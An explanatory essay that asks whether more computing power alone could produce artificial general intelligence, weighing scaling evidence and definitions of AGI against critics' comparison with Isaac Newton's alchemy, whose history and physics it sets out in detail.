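# Whether More Computing Power Alone Can Produce Artificial General Intelligence, and the Comparison with Alchemy

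## What it means for computing power to be enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers hold that enough computing power, applied to known methods, will produce it. Critics answer that nobody has shown this, and some of them compare the effort to the alchemy of Isaac Newton, who worked for decades from a wrong theory of matter. Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "enough", which people use for at least three different claims.

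### Compute, training and inference

Researchers call the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system its compute. They count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as one multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity. It measures how fast a chip works, as kilometres per hour measure speed and kilometres measure distance.)

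A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model and gradually change the parameters to improve its predictions. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Developers then add further stages, together called post-training, to teach it to follow instructions or work through problems. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, but developers can still use more computing power on each answer, for example by letting the model reason at length before it replies.

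*Tracking large-scale AI models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 10²³ FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is up to 5,000 times as much, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often treat the amount of training compute as proprietary, so newer models may well have passed Grok 4 without any public figure.

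These estimates should be treated with some care as evidence. Where developers publish the size of a model and its dataset, or the hardware and the length of the run, Epoch AI can calculate the compute fairly directly. Where they publish neither, Epoch's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates compute from benchmark scores, as it does for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A larger problem is that Epoch assumes a relation between compute and scores to get these figures, so they can't be used to prove that compute produces the scores.

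Whether a model used "more compute" also depends on what is counted. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, but it probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall when experiments are included.

### Three claims under one word

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. A baker cannot make a risen loaf without a hot oven, so heat is necessary. It is not sufficient, because dough without yeast comes out flat at any temperature. But whether one ingredient is enough depends on what is already in place, so a baker who has already made a good dough can truthfully say that it needs only heat.

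The same holds for compute. Few people in this dispute deny that AGI would take a great deal of it. They differ over what else has to be there, and so over which of these claims they are defending or attacking:

- The strict claim: more compute applied to today's methods is enough for AGI, with nothing else new.
- The broad claim: more compute is enough together with the data and the ordinary improvements in method that accompany it.
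- The limit claim: with unlimited compute, some procedure already known would be enough.

The right way to test the strict claim is to keep the method fixed, raise the compute and measure how the system's abilities change. The studies behind scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, come closest to this. If an ability stayed flat while compute rose a thousandfold, that would be strong evidence against the strict claim. Comparing successive commercial models gives much weaker evidence, because developers change the data and methods along with the compute, and outsiders cannot tell which change caused any improvement.

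The same record of commercial models is the right evidence for the broad claim, because that claim concerns the whole package. But the word "ordinary" makes the claim hard to test. If defenders call every new technique ordinary once it has worked, or critics call every one a breakthrough, they can never lose the argument. The claim is therefore testable only if someone says beforehand which improvements count as ordinary. One workable rule is that an improvement is ordinary if it lets developers reach the same result with less compute, and something more if it produces a result the old method would not have reached at any affordable scale. This rule will often be hard to apply, because nobody pays for the enormous run with the old method that would be needed to check.

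The limit claim is theoretical, and benchmark results provide little evidence about it. Suppose a computer generates every possible program up to a certain length and tests each one for a fixed time. With unlimited compute, it would find a generally intelligent program if one that short exists and if somebody has supplied a test that recognises it. Neither condition depends on the amount of compute. The procedure is also useless in practice because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs of just 1,000 bits, the equivalent of about 125 characters of text. By comparison, the largest known training run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

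If the strict claim is true, so are the other two. If today's methods need only more compute, they will still succeed with better data, and an unlimited supply of compute would include the amount they need. But neither of the other claims implies the strict one. Refuting the strict claim does not refute the broad claim, which is probably closer to what a company is betting on when it pays for researchers and data as well as chips. Similarly, proving the limit claim does not support the strict claim.

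### Who has to prove what

The claim that nobody has shown compute to be sufficient describes the current evidence, and it can be true even if compute is sufficient. It is a much stronger claim to say that somebody has shown compute to be insufficient, just as disproving a mathematical conjecture takes more than lacking a proof of it.

The most direct way to prove that computing power is enough is to build the system. Short of that, a defender must show that more compute reliably improves some measured quantity, that this quantity tracks the abilities that make up general intelligence, and that both relations continue beyond the range measured so far. A critic who says only that the case is unproven needs to find just one weak step. But a weak step doesn't justify predicting failure, which requires identifying an obstacle that applies to the specific claim in dispute. To defeat the strict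 claim, the obstacle must persist at every scale that people could reach with today's methods. To defeat the broad claim, it must also persist despite the ordinary improvements, and to defeat the limit claim, it must persist even with unlimited compute.

Fisher and Severini (2025), two Georgetown University scholars, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that most of the burden of proof falls on those who expect AGI, whom they call "transformationalists". They write that to justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon, transformationalists must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible, that people could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable must be *certain* of all this. A weaker version treats AGI as only likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this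 view, making the prospect depend on whether current trends continue and whether superintelligence is feasible.

Fisher and Severini's list demands more than the question about compute requires, because they are asking whether AI will transform society. They themselves treat how far current technologies can scale as a separate, highly technical question. The strict claim requires only that somebody can afford the necessary training run and that the run works, so it does not depend on a law of exponential progress. The first item on their list still applies, including the part about recognition, because a defender who cannot say how people would identify a general intelligence cannot show that compute produced one.

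Sceptics also come in a weak and a strong form on this account. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast technology over the long run but fit different curves to it. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make such forecasts meaningfully. Boden's doubt implies only that the claim has not been shown, and is not a prediction that AI will stall. Fisher and Severini also count the philosopher John Searle among the strong sceptics, but on their reading he ties intelligence to biology. If he is right, no amount of compute is enough on any of the three claims, or at least none is enough for *genuine* intelligence, which leaves open what a machine could do.

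A sceptic who forecasts a plateau has to defend that forecast too, and the record of such forecasts is mixed. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of predictions of endless exponential growth, argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the current share in the United States at about 92% and still rising. This miss shows how hard it is to predict where a curve will flatten, though it does not discredit S-curves, and Modis had offered the number as notional. Anyone who argues from "growth has limits" to "growth will stop short of AGI" has to make that kind of prediction.

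### How the answer changes with the definition

Whether computing power is enough depends on what counts as AGI, and the definitions in use differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human cognition, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

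The scores for individual abilities are more relevant to compute than the total. Between the two models, the score for mathematics rose from 4 points to the full 10, and the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that adding a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters might fix this. If they are right, the strict claim fails on their definition because the module would be something new, but the broad claim might survive. However, two models provide little evidence, and OpenAI changed far more than the compute between them. The scores are also a year old and cover no model later than GPT-5.

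*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records, uses a much more demanding definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. The median date among the superforecasters was 2047.

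The limit on cost means that a system needs enough compute to do the work and must also run cheaply enough. A system that reached the required standard only by using vast amounts of inference compute on every answer would satisfy most of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, but the Forecasting Research Institute would not count it. FutureSearch, in a comparison of how individual forecasters have changed their minds, uses a looser definition, under which most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. "Most" is far easier to satisfy than "every occupation", but this definition is stricter on price because the machine has to be cheaper than the person.

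Some definitions of AGI could settle the question by themselves. François Chollet, an AI researcher, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score that depends on vast resources is weak evidence of intelligence. *Levels of AGI*, a scheme from Google DeepMind, instead defines AGI by high performance over a wide range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition because finite resources could never produce such a system. If that is right, no attainable amount of computing power would be enough. But the objection works only if "a wide range" means close to every possible task, and a person who matches their colleagues at a few thousand tasks already has a wide range in the ordinary sense.

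In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested how the choice of definition affects the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He grouped the prominent definitions by what they measure. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under three other groups, including those based on psychological tests and on Chollet's learning efficiency. Economic definitions gave no verdict without data on whether machines were replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today. But the groups disagree because they measure different things, so the disagreement does not depend on his scores, and better models will not remove it.

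The cases that follow each bear on a different part of the question. Newton's alchemy comes first, because the analogy is only as good as the history behind it, followed by the arguments critics have built on that history. Two earlier charges of alchemy against AI research, by Hubert Dreyfus in 1965 and Ali Rahimi in 2017, are old enough that we can check how they turned out. The biological anchors forecast tries to estimate how much compute would be enough, and the scaling laws are the best measurements of what added compute achieves. The turn from GPT-4.5 to reasoning models bears on where the strict claim ends and the broad one begins, because progress there came with a change of method. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark was designed to resist scaling, so it is a hard test for the claim's defenders. The last case is a proposed proof that learning human-level AI is intractable, which attempts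 the harder task of showing that compute cannot be enough.

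## Newton's alchemy and the theory of matter behind it

Newton worked on alchemy for more than thirty years, mostly in secret, and he never made gold. Few people knew how much he had done until 1936, when Sotheby's auctioned the papers. Indiana University, whose Chymistry of Isaac Newton project is putting them online, counts at least 131 manuscripts and about a million words. ("Chymistry" is a seventeenth-century spelling. Historians use it because people at the time drew no firm line between alchemy and chemistry.)

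Much of this material is text that Newton copied or abridged from other alchemists, and scholars have sometimes mistaken it for his own work. The historian Betty Jo Teeter Dobbs credited him with a treatise called the *Clavis*, which turned out to be part of a letter that the American alchemist George Starkey wrote to the chemist Robert Boyle in 1651. So the million words are better evidence of how hard Newton studied alchemy than of what he believed about it.

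### In the laboratory

Newton's two laboratory notebooks run to 452 pages, and the larger one holds reading notes and experiments from at least 1669 to 1693. In *A preliminary reassessment of Newton's alchemy*, Newman (2016) disputes the older view that this alchemy was really a form of religion, since the word "God" occurs only once in the notebooks, in a passage Newton copied from Starkey. Newman also disputes the view that Newton wanted only chemical knowledge, since many of the pages deal openly with gold-making. These pages follow Starkey's method for a "sophic mercury", a special mercury that was supposed to lead to the philosophers' stone. Alchemists usually described the stone as a ruby-red substance that would turn molten base metal into gold.

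Starkey, who wrote as Eirenaeus Philalethes, was Newton's favourite alchemist. *Isaac Newton's Lost Alchemy Recipe Rediscovered* (Greshko, 2016) describes a sheet on which Newton copied one of Starkey's recipes and then wrote his own laboratory notes on the back. The recipe calls for a Fiery Dragon, some Doves of Diana and at least seven Eagles of mercury. Alchemists used such names to conceal their ingredients, and Newton did the same in his notebooks. In a WPR interview, *Isaac Newton's Secret Alchemy*, Newman says that nobody has worked out what Newton meant by the "green lion".

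Newman's team has repeated some of the experiments whose ingredients they could identify. They built a working copy of one of Newton's furnaces because a charcoal fire gives off a different mixture of gases from a modern electric furnace, which can change the result. They made a purple alloy of copper and antimony that Newton called "the net", a star-patterned crystalline antimony, and tree-like growths of silver. Newton was evidently a capable experimenter whose recipes gave real products, though none of them was a step towards gold and he had no way of knowing that.

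A letter of 26 April 1676, which The Newton Project has transcribed, gives some idea of how much Newton believed in alchemy. Boyle had just published an account of a mercury that grew hot when he mixed it with gold, without saying how to prepare it. Newton, writing to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, was mostly unenthusiastic. He guessed that the mercury carried coarse particles of metal that shook the gold apart, much as the salt particles in an acid attack what they dissolve, and he saw little use for it in medicine or chemistry. But because others who knew the method had concealed it, he thought it might lead to something "more noble" that would do immense damage if published, "if there should be any verity in the Hermetick writers" (the alchemists). He trusted that Boyle would keep "high silence" until somebody competent had judged the matter.

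In the interview, Newman describes Newton as really worried that radical secrets would get loose, but Newton is more guarded in the letter. He attaches an "if" to nearly everything he writes about the alchemical masters, including whether they existed. He seems to have thought transmutation, the turning of one chemical element into another, likely enough to justify precautions, but he was not sure.

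### Why lead might become gold

The hope rested on a theory of what metals are. Medieval alchemists, first in the Arabic-speaking world and then in Europe, held that all metals were compounds of the same few principles, usually "mercury" and "sulphur", terms that meant something more general than the ordinary substances. They thought lead differed from gold because its principles were less pure or combined in the wrong proportion. On this theory, making gold from lead was like making bronze from copper and tin, because both meant changing the composition to get a different metal.

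Everyday observation seemed to support transmutation. Many lead ores contain some silver, so smelters regularly obtained silver from lead, and it was easy to suppose that some of the lead had turned into silver. Newton noted "the instance of turning iron into copper". He was probably thinking of a well-known effect in which iron left in certain mine waters dissolves and copper already dissolved in the water takes its place.

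Newton added his own theory of how nature brings about such changes. In an early manuscript, "Of Natures obvious laws & processes in vegetation", he supposed that metals grow, decay and regenerate inside the earth somewhat as trees do above it. He also divided chemical change into two kinds. Ordinary reactions only joined or separated fairly large particles, and a reaction was of this kind if the original ingredients could be recovered. His model was an experiment in which Boyle burned saltpetre with charcoal, added nitric acid to the remaining solid, and got saltpetre again. True transmutation had to happen at a much finer level, where tiny "seeds" of mature matter brought less mature matter to their own condition. According to Newman's interview, Newton tried in many of his experiments to copy these underground processes by making metals more and more volatile.

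Newton's interest in alchemy was not eccentric for his time. Indiana University's historians call gold-making a normal pursuit for most people who worked in chemical medicine, metallurgy and chemical technology, and Boyle and the philosopher John Locke both took part in it. Nobody could yet tell a chemical reaction from a nuclear one. Alchemy was a sensible field for Newton to study because he wanted to know what matter fundamentally is, and alchemy promised a way to transform it.

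Parts of the theory were also correct. Matter consists of small particles, and they keep their identity when they enter a compound. Newman points out the irony that alchemists, who wanted to change substances into one another, became the first experimenters to argue that chemical species are fixed. Newton was also right that transmutation takes place at a deeper level than ordinary chemistry, but he was wrong to think that something he could prepare in a furnace would reach that level.

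Newton's alchemy may also have helped his work in optics. Between about 1666 and 1669 he showed that white light is a mixture by splitting it into colours and then recombining them, much as Boyle had split and recombined saltpetre. Newman thinks Newton took the idea from Boyle, because the notebook with the optical experiments also contains notes on Boyle's, and because Newton borrowed "redintegration", the chemists' unusual word for putting a substance back together. This is good circumstantial evidence, although the order in which Newton wrote the notes is unclear. There is much less evidence for the more famous claim that alchemy gave him the idea of gravity. Newman finds no direct evidence for it in the manuscripts that its supporters cite.

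### Weighing everything

Alchemists did weigh things, though people often say they lacked exact measurement. The Flemish chemist Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a five-pound willow in two hundred pounds of dried soil and watered it for five years. The tree then weighed about 169 pounds and the soil had lost only a couple of ounces, so he concluded that the wood came from water. His weighing was sound, but he didn't account for the air, from which trees take their carbon.

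Eighteenth-century chemists learned to collect gases and weigh them along with everything else. Antoine Lavoisier, a French chemist and tax official, used weighing to test a supposed transmutation. Chemists had long noticed that water boiled in glass leaves an earthy powder, and some believed that the water was turning into earth. Beginning in 1768, Lavoisier heated water in a sealed glass vessel for 101 days. The powder appeared, but the total weight did not change. The empty vessel had become lighter by nearly the weight of the powder, so the powder had come from the glass.

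Weighing also changed chemists' view of metals. A metal gets heavier when it turns to powder in a hot fire. If the metal were a compound breaking up into its principles, the powder should weigh less than the metal, unless one of the principles had negative weight, as a few chemists were willing to suppose. Lavoisier showed that the metal was taking up part of the air, the gas he named oxygen. The metal was therefore the simpler substance and the powder the compound, the reverse of what the old theory required.

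In his 1789 textbook, Lavoisier defined an element as the last point that chemical analysis can reach, and he listed gold, lead, mercury and iron as separate elements. By this definition, lead contains no ingredients that a chemist could rearrange into gold. But Lavoisier allowed that his elements might turn out to be compounds once somebody found a way to divide them. He had therefore not shown that transmutation was impossible, only that there was no longer a reason to expect it from chemistry. Many academic chemists had already given up gold-making decades earlier, largely because of its reputation for fraud.

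### Changing the nucleus

The explanation came with the discovery of the atomic nucleus. An atom's element depends on the number of protons, the positively charged particles in its nucleus. Gold has 79 and lead has 82. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around the nucleus but don't change the number of protons, so no sequence of reactions can turn lead into gold.

Physicists observed natural transmutation before they could cause it. In 1901 and 1902 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, established that radioactive thorium was spontaneously changing into other elements. In 1919 Rutherford reported the first artificial case. He had fired fast particles from a radioactive source into nitrogen and knocked out protons, and later work showed that the nitrogen had become oxygen. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium into helium in 1932 with protons from an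 accelerator. Physicists at Harvard made radioactive gold in 1941 by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons, and around 1980 a group at Berkeley that included Glenn Seaborg made tiny amounts of gold from bismuth.

Turning lead into gold took longer. Gibney (2025) reports that physicists observed it between 2002 and 2004 at an older accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The best measurement is in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV* (ALICE Collaboration, 2024), published in a journal in 2025. ALICE is a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where two beams of lead nuclei travel in opposite directions at almost the speed of light. When two nuclei narrowly miss each other, the electric field of one hits the other as a brief, intense pulse of light. This sometimes knocks out three protons and leaves a gold nucleus.

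The collaboration estimates that the collider made about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ grams of gold this way between 2015 and 2018. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* puts that at about 86 billion nuclei, each of which lasted a tiny fraction of a second before it hit the equipment and broke up. At the top rate CERN gives for the ALICE collision point, 89,000 nuclei a second, making one gram would take about a billion years. The physicists did not observe the gold directly, because the collider cannot identify the nuclei that remain in the beam pipe. They counted the escaping protons and used a model to infer gold from the loss of three protons. The model agrees fairly well with older CERN experiments, which did identify the nuclei, so the inference looks safe even if the exact amount is uncertain.

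### How hot the furnace would have to be

We can calculate how far Newton was from success. Physicists measure energies on this scale in electronvolts, where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. A particle's typical thermal energy is the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. At 1,500 K, about the temperature of a good charcoal furnace, this gives 0.13 electronvolts.

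Chemical reactions need energies not far above that. If a reaction has a barrier of 1 electronvolt, the fraction of particles with enough energy to cross it is roughly e^(−1/0.13), or about one in two thousand. Since atoms in a hot liquid collide trillions of times a second, the reaction goes quickly.

Pulling a single proton out of a lead nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts, some 60 million times the thermal energy in the furnace. At that energy, the same formula gives a fraction of about 1 in 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, a 1 followed by 27 million zeros, while the whole earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Turning lead into gold means removing three protons, which takes about 25 million electronvolts, or nearly 200 million times the thermal energy. The light that knocked out most of the protons at ALICE had even more energy, over 140 million electronvolts.

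A hotter furnace would not have helped. At 3,000 K, which no alchemist could reach, the fraction rises to about 1 in 10¹³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is an increase by a factor with more than 13 million zeros, but the expected amount of gold is still effectively zero. An alchemist who raised the temperature step by step would have seen metals melt and new compounds form, but he could not have learned from these results how far he was from changing a nucleus.

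Yet enough heat can change nuclei. The centre of the sun is at about 15 million K, ten thousand times hotter than the furnace, and there hydrogen turns into helium through a series of reactions that the physicist Hans Bethe and others had worked out by 1939. The typical thermal energy is still only about 1,300 electronvolts, far less than two hydrogen nuclei need to overcome their electrical repulsion. Some fuse anyway because a few nuclei move much faster than the rest, and because quantum mechanics lets some pass through the energy barrier without enough energy to go over it. Even so, the average proton in the sun takes billions of years to fuse.

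Lead would remain lead in the sun, because 1,300 electronvolts is still thousands of times too little to remove a proton. In some exploding stars the temperature reaches two or three billion K, more than a million times that of the furnace, and the radiation does knock protons and neutrons out of heavy nuclei. Most of the gold in the universe probably formed differently, in events such as collisions between neutron stars. There, lighter nuclei absorb many neutrons, which are not repelled because they have no electric charge. Some of these neutrons later decay into protons.

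## Newton's alchemy as an argument against AI

Critics have used Newton's alchemy in at least four arguments against AI. The conclusion of two is that people know too little about minds to make confident forecasts, and the conclusion of a third is that machines can never have one particular ability. Only the fourth is a direct argument that more computing power won't be enough.

### Four versions of the comparison

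*Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski published on his site Idle Words, mainly attacks the fear that a machine could rapidly improve itself and take over the world. Near the end he says that our understanding of the mind is where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. He credits the alchemists with keeping notebooks, experimenting carefully and recognizing that matter consists of small particles. But some of their clues misled them. Mercury seemed important because it was the only metal they knew that was liquid at room temperature, and they had no idea how much more complex a piece of wood is than a rock. Cegłowski suspects that people who study the mind are making similar mistakes without knowing which ones. He doesn't predict that AI will fail, and even imagines sending Newton a modern chemistry textbook, from which Newton would learn that transmutation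 works.

In a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, imagines bringing Newton to the present and handing him an iPhone in the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge. Newton sees it play films, do arithmetic and shine without a flame. He doesn't know how it works, so he can't guess that it needs recharging, and he might well wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold. Brooks concludes that nobody can know the limits of a technology they don't understand, and that claims about it become impossible to refute. He puts AGI in this category because, he argues, we have no real idea how to build it or whether it can exist. He would like it to exist, and says this is why he works on robots and AI.

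In *Pursuit of the AI Singularity Is Modern Alchemy* (Mind Matters, 2019), Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, rejects the idea of a "singularity", in which AI writes better AI, which then writes better AI still. He thinks this would take creativity, and that computer code can't be creative, just as lead can't become gold. By computer creativity he means a program doing something it was not programmed to do. An AI trained on Bach that writes more Bach is only imitating, he says, but one that produced something like Wagner or Stravinsky would be creative. He also does not count the surprising moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as creative, because AlphaGo was doing what its developers had trained it to do, which was play Go.

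The fourth version is by Jack Baruth, who writes mostly about cars. He must have written his undated Washington Examiner column, *When Isaac Newton was stupid, and what it means for AI*, between the end of 2022 and January 2025, since he discusses ChatGPT and calls Donald Trump the former president. According to Baruth, scientists believed for years that a computer would become self-aware once it reached a "critical mass" of computing power. In the 1970s and 1980s, they set that level at or below the power of a $149 phone today. When nothing happened, they kept raising it, eventually to 100 billion neurons, the scale of the human brain. A supercomputer of that size, DeepSouth, was about to start up when he wrote. He doubted that it would become a person, since "we haven't gotten chimpanzee performance out of chimpanzee-scale computers".

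The physicist David Deutsch made a similar point in 2012, when he wrote that expecting to create an AGI without understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

### The argument they have in common

None of these authors sets out the argument step by step. Most of what they say fits into the following version:

1. Newton and other alchemists tried to make gold from a wrong theory of what metals are.
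2. They failed, and more skill or more heat would not have saved them, because nothing they did could change the part of an atom that makes it gold.
3. AI researchers have no correct theory of what intelligence is.
4. People without a correct theory of a thing cannot produce it by putting more resources into the methods they already have.
5. Therefore AI researchers will not produce AGI by putting more computing power into today's methods.

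Cegłowski accepts the history and says that we don't understand the mind, but he concludes only that confident predictions about superintelligence are premature, not that success is impossible. Brooks also claims only that we are ignorant, and he doesn't mention Newton's experiments. He adds that ignorance makes people credulous, but by the same argument, someone who doesn't know the limits of a technology can't say that it will fall short either.

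Marks doesn't need the step about missing theories because he thinks he knows what machines lack. His conclusion is therefore much stronger than the others' and also the easiest to test. Baruth comes closest to making the whole argument. He says that we understand consciousness hardly better than Newton did, that nobody has a road map to "strong AI", and that bigger computers have already disappointed. By strong AI he means a general intelligence that can think *and feel*, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

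The history in the first two steps is sound, since a charcoal furnace supplies tens of millions of times too little energy per atom to turn one element into another. The third step is also largely right, but it leaves out a difference between Newton and AI researchers. Newton had a detailed but wrong theory, and he spent decades pursuing special mercuries because of it. AI researchers have much less theory of intelligence to mislead them, and they rely more on trying things and measuring the results.

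The fourth step is false as it stands. Evolution produced intelligent animals without any theory, and parents produce intelligent children without one. People have also built working machines before anyone could explain them, as the reply to Ali Rahimi's charge of alchemy will show. The weaker claim that people *rarely* succeed this way may be true, but one example can't establish how often they do.

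No leading defender of scaling seems to have explicitly answered the Newton comparison. The replies below therefore come from defenders' general arguments or from facts the critics accept.

### Chimpanzee-scale computers

Of the four arguments, only Baruth's remark about chimpanzees deals with the amount of compute. It works well against the idea that a computer will become intelligent just by being big enough. The literary scholar Ted Underwood made a related point in an exchange that the blogger William Benzon quotes in New Savanna (2022). Underwood wrote that speed, parallel processing and memory are the parts of thinking that clearly scale, and that laptops already have superhuman amounts of them without being masterminds.

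But a computer does nothing without a program, so neither observation tells us much about the strict claim, which is about today's training methods run at larger scale. A fair test would be to train a network with roughly the capacity of a chimpanzee's brain on something like a chimpanzee's experience and see what it could do, but nobody has done this. It would also be hard to choose a computer of the right size, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, as the biological anchors forecast will show.

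"Chimpanzee performance" isn't a single level either, because computers have passed chimpanzees in some abilities and remain behind in others. When Baruth wrote, ChatGPT could already produce a rhyming poem, which no chimpanzee can do, while any healthy chimpanzee can climb a tree. Baruth knows this, because he mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier to build into machines than the physical skills that animals have.

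### What the existence of brains proves

The most obvious difference between AGI and alchemy is that everybody has seen a thinking being, while nobody in Newton's time had seen lead become gold. Before he criticises anything, Cegłowski accepts that minds exist and that the brain is ordinary matter, though he notes that the physicist Roger Penrose would disagree. If Cegłowski is right about the brain, Brooks is too cautious when he says that we have no idea whether AGI can exist, because at least one arrangement of matter already has general intelligence. The remaining doubts are about whether people can build another, and out of what.

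However, an existence proof doesn't show anyone how to build what it proves possible. Some alchemists wanted to make an artificial human being, and every living person was proof that human beings could exist. In *Alchemy, Mythology, and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Lenn Goodman describes the instructions in the Arabic writings attributed to Jābir ibn Hayyan. The alchemist builds a crystal or stone mould in the desired shape, adds sperm or a piece of flesh along with drugs in the right balance, and spins the apparatus. Jābir told his critics that they had no proof it was impossible. He also argued that people who could already make minerals, plants and lower animals could surely make one more species. He was right that human beings can come from ordinary materials, but his method had no chance of producing one.

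The lack of an existence proof for gold-making also matters less than it seems. Radioactive rocks and stars were changing one element into another throughout Newton's lifetime, but nobody could recognise it. People instead mistook other processes for transmutation, such as the appearance of silver when lead was smelted. An alchemist who reasoned carefully from what he could see would have correctly concluded that transmutation was possible, but he would have based this on false examples.

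The existence of brains supports the limit claim about compute most strongly. If a brain is ordinary matter, a computer with unlimited power could simulate one in full detail and have its abilities. But someone would first have to measure a brain in enough detail to start the simulation, and no amount of compute can provide that measurement. Brains give the strict claim very little support, because a language model learns from text very differently from how a child develops. Goodman thinks this difference is fundamental. In his view, thinking requires having a body and caring about things, so a machine that only processes information isn't thinking. If he is right, compute would not be enough by itself, although a robot with a body and something at stake might still think.

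### Whether the scores measure the right thing

AI researchers also have a long record of measured improvement, which alchemists lacked. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that scaling still works so well that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon. Newton could make a furnace hotter or mercury purer, but he had no way to measure how close he was to making gold, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues can score a model as a percentage of their definition of AGI.

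Alchemists believed they could see progress. Many recipes for the philosophers' stone described a series of colours, usually black, then white, then red. A worker whose mixture turned black took it as a sign that he was on the right path. The colours were real and repeatable, but they had nothing to do with making gold. A critic can argue that gains in benchmark scores are likewise real and repeatable but have nothing to do with general intelligence.

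Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes this criticism without mentioning colours. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, must at first mean doing well on intelligence tests. Examiners could therefore score the tests without knowing what the scores measured. Brock adds that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence. He thinks nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

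Brooks makes the more practical objection that software's performance on one task can give a false idea of its competence. When a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee, we assume they also know roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and whether a person can eat one. In 2017, software could label the photo but could not answer the other questions. The example is now out of date, since ordinary chatbots can answer all of them. His warning still applies to newer abilities, because a model can do well on one hard task and fail at another that would be easy for any person who could do the first.

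Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, also expects progress to slow, because the more people know, the harder it is to learn more. According to Mukunda, AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right answers, but curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. If he is right, an average over today's benchmarks will overstate progress, since benchmarks are easiest to write for the fields where AI does best.

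How much these objections matter depends on whether intelligence is like gold. In 1620 the philosopher Francis Bacon suggested that someone who could produce yellowness, weight, softness and gold's other properties could make gold by combining them in one body. The plan was reasonable but would have failed, because gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus, and a metal could match its colour and softness without being gold. A developer who tries to reach AGI one benchmark at a time is following a similar plan.

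The plan is much better for AGI than it was for gold, provided that AGI means the ability to do what people can do. Under that definition, AGI has no hidden property beyond those abilities. A system that could do every relevant task would be an AGI even if it worked in an unfamiliar way, and each task it masters is part of the goal. The tasks in a benchmark are only a sample, however, so a developer who trains for them can still overestimate the system. Baruth and Goodman want something more than performance, such as feeling or caring, so neither benchmark scores nor anything else a machine does can satisfy them.

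### Gold by other means

Marks writes that lead can't be turned into gold. This is true of chemical methods, but physicists at CERN have done it with colliding beams. Cegłowski and Goodman both mention that transmutation turned out to be possible. So the history doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible, only the narrower claim that people can spend centuries pursuing something possible with a method that will never produce it.

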